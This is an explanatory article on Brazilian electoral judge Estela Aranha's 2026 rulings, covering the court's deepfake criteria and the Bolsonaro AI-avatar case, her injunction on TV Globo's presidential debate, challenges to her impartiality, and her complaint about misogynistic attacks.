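In August 2026 Aranha warned about AI's advance in politics and argued that voters have a right to authenticity, according to Meio News' *Ministra do TSE alerta para avanço da IA*. The name suggests a right to know whether a recording of a politician is genuine, which would belong to the viewer rather than the politician.

In March 2026 the court had already banned deepfakes that help or harm a candidate, though it allowed campaigns to use AI in their advertising if they labelled it. The ban applies even if the person in the video has given permission, according to Bahia Notícias' *TSE forma maioria para livrar Flávio Bolsonaro de punição*. Permission would be enough under the draft Civil Code, but it doesn't stop voters from mistaking the video for a real recording. A candidate who breaks the ban can lose their registration, because the court may treat the deepfake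 as an abuse of political power and a misuse of the media.

### The Bolsonaro avatar

A difficult case soon arose under the rules. In July, at the national convention that made Flávio Bolsonaro its candidate, the Liberal Party (PL) showed an AI video of his father, the former president Jair Bolsonaro. The avatar said he was "imprisoned and silenced by an arbitrary decision" and asked supporters to welcome Flávio "with open arms", according to TVT News' *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026). The convention was also streamed live on YouTube.

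A federation of left-wing parties led by the PT asked the court to remove the video and fine Flávio. It argued that the video was campaigning before the legal start date and broke the deepfake ban. Flávio's lawyers answered that a message to a party's own convention is not campaign advertising. They also stressed that the delegates had been warned that the video was AI, according to Grecchi (2026), in *Eleições 2026*.

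The judges planned to meet on 13 August to look for common ground but postponed the meeting. Fuzeira (2026) reported in *O que esperar do veredicto do TSE sobre o uso de deepfakes* that they seemed likely at that point to reaffirm the March ban. One group wanted to prohibit even small AI edits to pictures and sound, to keep the electoral courts from being flooded with disputes over individual cases. Others disagreed about the penalty, and some thought a fine would be enough.

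Instead, the court narrowed the ban. Its ruling of 1 September set three criteria for an unlawful deepfake, which Terra's *TSE define critérios para deepfake em campanha* (2026) lists:

- the content is synthetic, so AI or a similar technology made or altered it;
- it is realistic enough to confuse a voter;
- it creates or alters the image or voice of a person, who may be living, dead or fictitious.

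Stylised avatars, drawings and unrealistic caricatures are therefore allowed. Technical improvements to a picture or soundtrack are also allowed, as are graphics such as logos. The court also decided that it would punish a deepfake only if a campaign used it as electoral propaganda.

The Bolsonaro video seems to meet all three criteria. AI produced it, its makers wanted it to look and sound like him, and he is a living person. Its realism is open to some argument because the delegates knew what they were watching, though people who saw a clip online might have missed the warning. According to Meio News' *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular* (2026), the test is whether the content is realistic enough to simulate a real recording, which doesn't depend on what anyone told the audience.

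Flávio won on the propaganda question. Kassio Nunes Marques, the court's president and the rapporteur in the case, said that support addressed to party members is not necessarily propaganda aimed at voters. He considered the convention a closed event despite the live stream and saw no attempt to get around electoral law, according to *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio por vídeo de Bolsonaro* (Abrão, 2026). The avatar's closing line mentioned the office Flávio was seeking, but Nunes Marques did not consider it a call for citizens to vote for Flávio.

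The judges divided differently on different points:

| Question | Result | Aranha's vote |
|---|---|---|
| Should the court act against the video? | No, by 4 to 3 | In the minority |
| Does the deepfake ban cover only electoral propaganda? | Yes, by 5 to 2 | In the majority |
| Does streaming a convention automatically turn a message of support into early propaganda? | No, by 4 to 3 | Almost certainly in the minority |

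Aranha agreed with Nunes Marques about the kind of material the ban covers but disagreed about this video. Together with Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, who had chaired the commission of jurists on AI, and Floriano de Azevedo Marques, she held that even if the video was lawful inside the convention, it stopped being lawful once it was broadcast live on social networks.

Her two fellow dissenters wanted a wider ban. Villas Bôas Cueva argued that synthetic content is a deepfake whenever someone intends it to help or harm a candidate, however unrealistic it looks. Azevedo Marques thought the March rules already prohibited deepfakes broadly. A wide ban is easier to apply because judges don't have to decide during a campaign how lifelike a video is. It also gives campaigns less reason to test the limits.

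André Mendonça, the court's vice-president, voted with Nunes Marques for the narrow definition. His reasoning received little coverage, so the argument for that definition comes mainly from the opinion he joined and its exceptions. The argument is that, without a test of realism, a candidate could lose their registration over a cartoon or a cleaned-up soundtrack that deceives nobody.

The realism test is fairly easy to defend on those grounds, but the treatment of conventions is harder. A party can show a convincing fake to its delegates and stream it to the whole country, and may well escape punishment if the script contains no request for votes. The court did keep some discretion, because judges must still consider the content, language, audience and context in each case. But a viewer who mistakes the avatar for the real Bolsonaro is equally mistaken whether or not the video includes a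 request for votes. Aranha's dissent fits her argument about authenticity, though by limiting the ban to propaganda she also accepted that some political deepfakes would remain legal.

### The TV Globo debate

A month later Aranha made a more controversial decision, this time on her own. TV Globo, Brazil's largest broadcaster, had scheduled a presidential debate for 1 October, three days before the first round of voting. Lula was not going to attend and had arranged a live interview with the podcast *Flow* for the same time.

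Under Globo's rules, an absent candidate's lectern would stay on the set, empty and labelled, and the other candidates could address questions to him in one round. Lula's coalition asked the electoral court to stop this. A few hours before the debate, Aranha granted an injunction, a provisional order that a single judge can give before a case is decided. Borges (2026) reported in *Estela Aranha proíbe Globo de exibir púlpito vazio de Lula em debate* that the order barred Globo from showing Lula's empty lectern and from letting his rivals put questions to him.

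She gave three main reasons. First, in a passage quoted in Terra's *Quem é Estela Aranha, a ministra do TSE que mudou regra* (2026), she wrote that Globo's format created a separate space for remarks about an absent candidate, without the exchange of arguments that defines a debate. This could put the candidates on an unequal footing. Second, she thought that repeatedly showing the lectern could do more than inform viewers that Lula had stayed away. Third, she argued that attendance is voluntary and that a candidate who stays away loses the chance to speak but should not suffer consequences that amount to coercion, according to IstoÉ's *Ministra do TSE que decidiu sobre debate declarou voto em Lula* (2026).

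The argument applies more strongly to the questions than to the lectern. Each rival would have had the chance to ask a question that nobody could answer, which is in effect a speech. The lectern only showed that Lula had chosen not to come. Brazil's elections law lets a broadcaster hold a debate without a candidate it has invited in good time, so Aranha was right that he didn't have to attend. But it doesn't follow that his absence shouldn't count against him with viewers. He also had a live audience of his own that evening, which makes the supposed disadvantage look smaller.

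Gilmar Mendes, a Supreme Court justice, had also issued an order that day, telling Globo a few hours before the debate to include Renan Santos, the candidate of the Missão party. The Supreme Court had been intervening in the campaign for some time. *STF e eleições 2026* (Rechmann, 2026) had already described rulings on religious fake news, the Bolsa Família welfare programme and the use of AI.

Flávio Bolsonaro also announced that he would not take part, which left the debate without either of the leading candidates. Globo then cancelled it, saying that court decisions made shortly before the broadcast had created legal uncertainty and interfered with rules it had already set. VEJA described Aranha's order as one of several injunctions that influenced the cancellation, which seems about right. Her order would have changed the staging and one round of questions, while Gilmar Mendes's would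 have added a participant. It is impossible to tell whether Globo would have gone ahead if it had faced only one of these orders, or if Flávio had stayed.

Associations of broadcasters, radio stations and newspapers supported Globo and criticised the Supreme Court, according to a headline on Terra. The press-freedom objection also applies to Aranha's order, perhaps more directly. She told Globo in advance what it could not film and which questions it could not allow, leaving it almost no time to appeal. The best reply is that a debate days before an election differs from ordinary journalism because Brazilian law regulates it to keep the contest fair, and that an order given after the broadcast would have come too late to help. That justifies acting quickly but does not show that an empty lectern is unfair.

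Because the debate was cancelled, her injunction had nothing to regulate. There is no public sign that the full court later ruled on whether the injunction was correct.

### The dispute over her impartiality

Within a day, critics questioned whether Aranha should have decided a request from Lula's campaign. She had worked for his government at the Ministry of Justice and then as his adviser. Critics also circulated a video from the second round of the 2022 election, in which she said she would vote for Lula against Jair Bolsonaro. She said lawyers had no other option if they wanted to stop growing authoritarianism and defend democracy.

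Amantéa also found three donations that Aranha made to left-wing candidates before she became a judge: R$800 in 2004, R$1,000 in 2018 and R$750 in 2022. The sums were small, and none went to Lula. Her recent work for him and her public declaration of support are more serious.

Brazil's Electoral Code lets any interested party ask for a judge of the court to step aside. The grounds include partisan bias and those in ordinary procedural law, such as close friendship with one of the parties. Having worked for a government does not automatically disqualify a judge. A challenger would have to persuade the court that Aranha's record amounted to bias, and there is no public record of a ruling on such a challenge. She does not appear to have answered the criticism publicly. IstoÉ pointed out that her declaration in 2022 does not by itself prove a partisan motive, and that her order gave legal reasons.

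A rule that excluded everyone with a political past would affect several of her colleagues. Mendonça, who voted in the avatar case, was Jair Bolsonaro's justice minister. Dias Toffoli, another member, had been a lawyer for the PT and Lula's attorney general. Aranha's case is still somewhat harder than theirs, because she had left Lula's staff only about twenty months before the debate and his campaign was asking for the order.

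In August 2026 Aranha ordered Lula's campaign to withdraw an advertisement linking Flávio Bolsonaro to crimes and criminal organisations. In another decision she ordered the removal of posts that tied him to criminal gangs. These rulings are good evidence that she didn't always side with Lula, but they don't show whether she should have heard the debate case.

On 4 December, after Lula had won the election, Aranha voted to approve his campaign's accounts without reservations, as Terra's *TSE tem maioria para aprovar prestação de contas de Lula e Alckmin* (2026) reported. The court's technical staff had recommended that the campaign return R$1 million, and electoral prosecutors wanted R$394,000. Toffoli, the rapporteur, rejected all the irregularities they had raised. By that afternoon, Aranha and two other judges had joined him, forming a majority.

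### The session of 26 November

The debate order also brought Aranha a wave of abuse, which she described at a court session on 26 November. The judges were hearing the case of a councillor in Cassilândia, a town in Mato Grosso do Sul, whose microphone had been cut off during a council meeting. Aranha, the only woman on the court, said that men who call for more women in the higher courts are insincere. When a colleague is under attack, "absolutely no one cares", she said, according to Bahia Notícias' *Ministra cobra TSE*.

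*Ministra do TSE expõe ataques e cobra apoio dos colegas* (Abrão, 2026) gives the fullest account of the exchange. Aranha said that she had received hundreds of misogynistic messages, that people had leaked private information about her, and that someone had threatened that she would never again walk down the street in peace. She acknowledged that the court had given her security after death threats, as it had done for other judges, but complained that it had not investigated the attacks as political violence against a woman. Only one colleague, Antonio Carlos Ferreira, had written to her, and he had since left the court.

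Nunes Marques replied that the court had acted on everything that reached his office, and asked whether she had filed an official report. He said the only concern she had brought to him was her personal safety, and that he had strengthened her protection. He called the attacks serious but said he could not have offered solidarity because he had not known the details. He added that all the judges, including him, had faced attacks.

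Aranha answered that she had told him, and had raised the attacks more than once in open session and at court events. She admitted she had not made a formal complaint. She explained that he had already ordered an assessment of threats to the court's staff during the election, and said she was not criticising him personally.

Mendonça objected to her claim that no colleague had shown her solidarity, even in private. He recalled a phone call of almost an hour in which she told him about her difficulties, including pressure from members of other courts, and he expressed his support. He also regretted how she had raised the matter.

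The two sides partly disagree about what counts as support. They agree about the security, and a private call is not the public backing or the investigation she wanted. But Mendonça's account, if accurate, contradicts her statement about private solidarity. The dispute with Nunes Marques should be easier to resolve, since recordings of earlier sessions would show what she had said in front of him.

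Aranha said she would now put her complaint in writing. She had also spoken to Raquel Branquinho, a prosecutor who works on electoral cases and had offered to take action. By early December there was no public sign of a formal complaint or an investigation.
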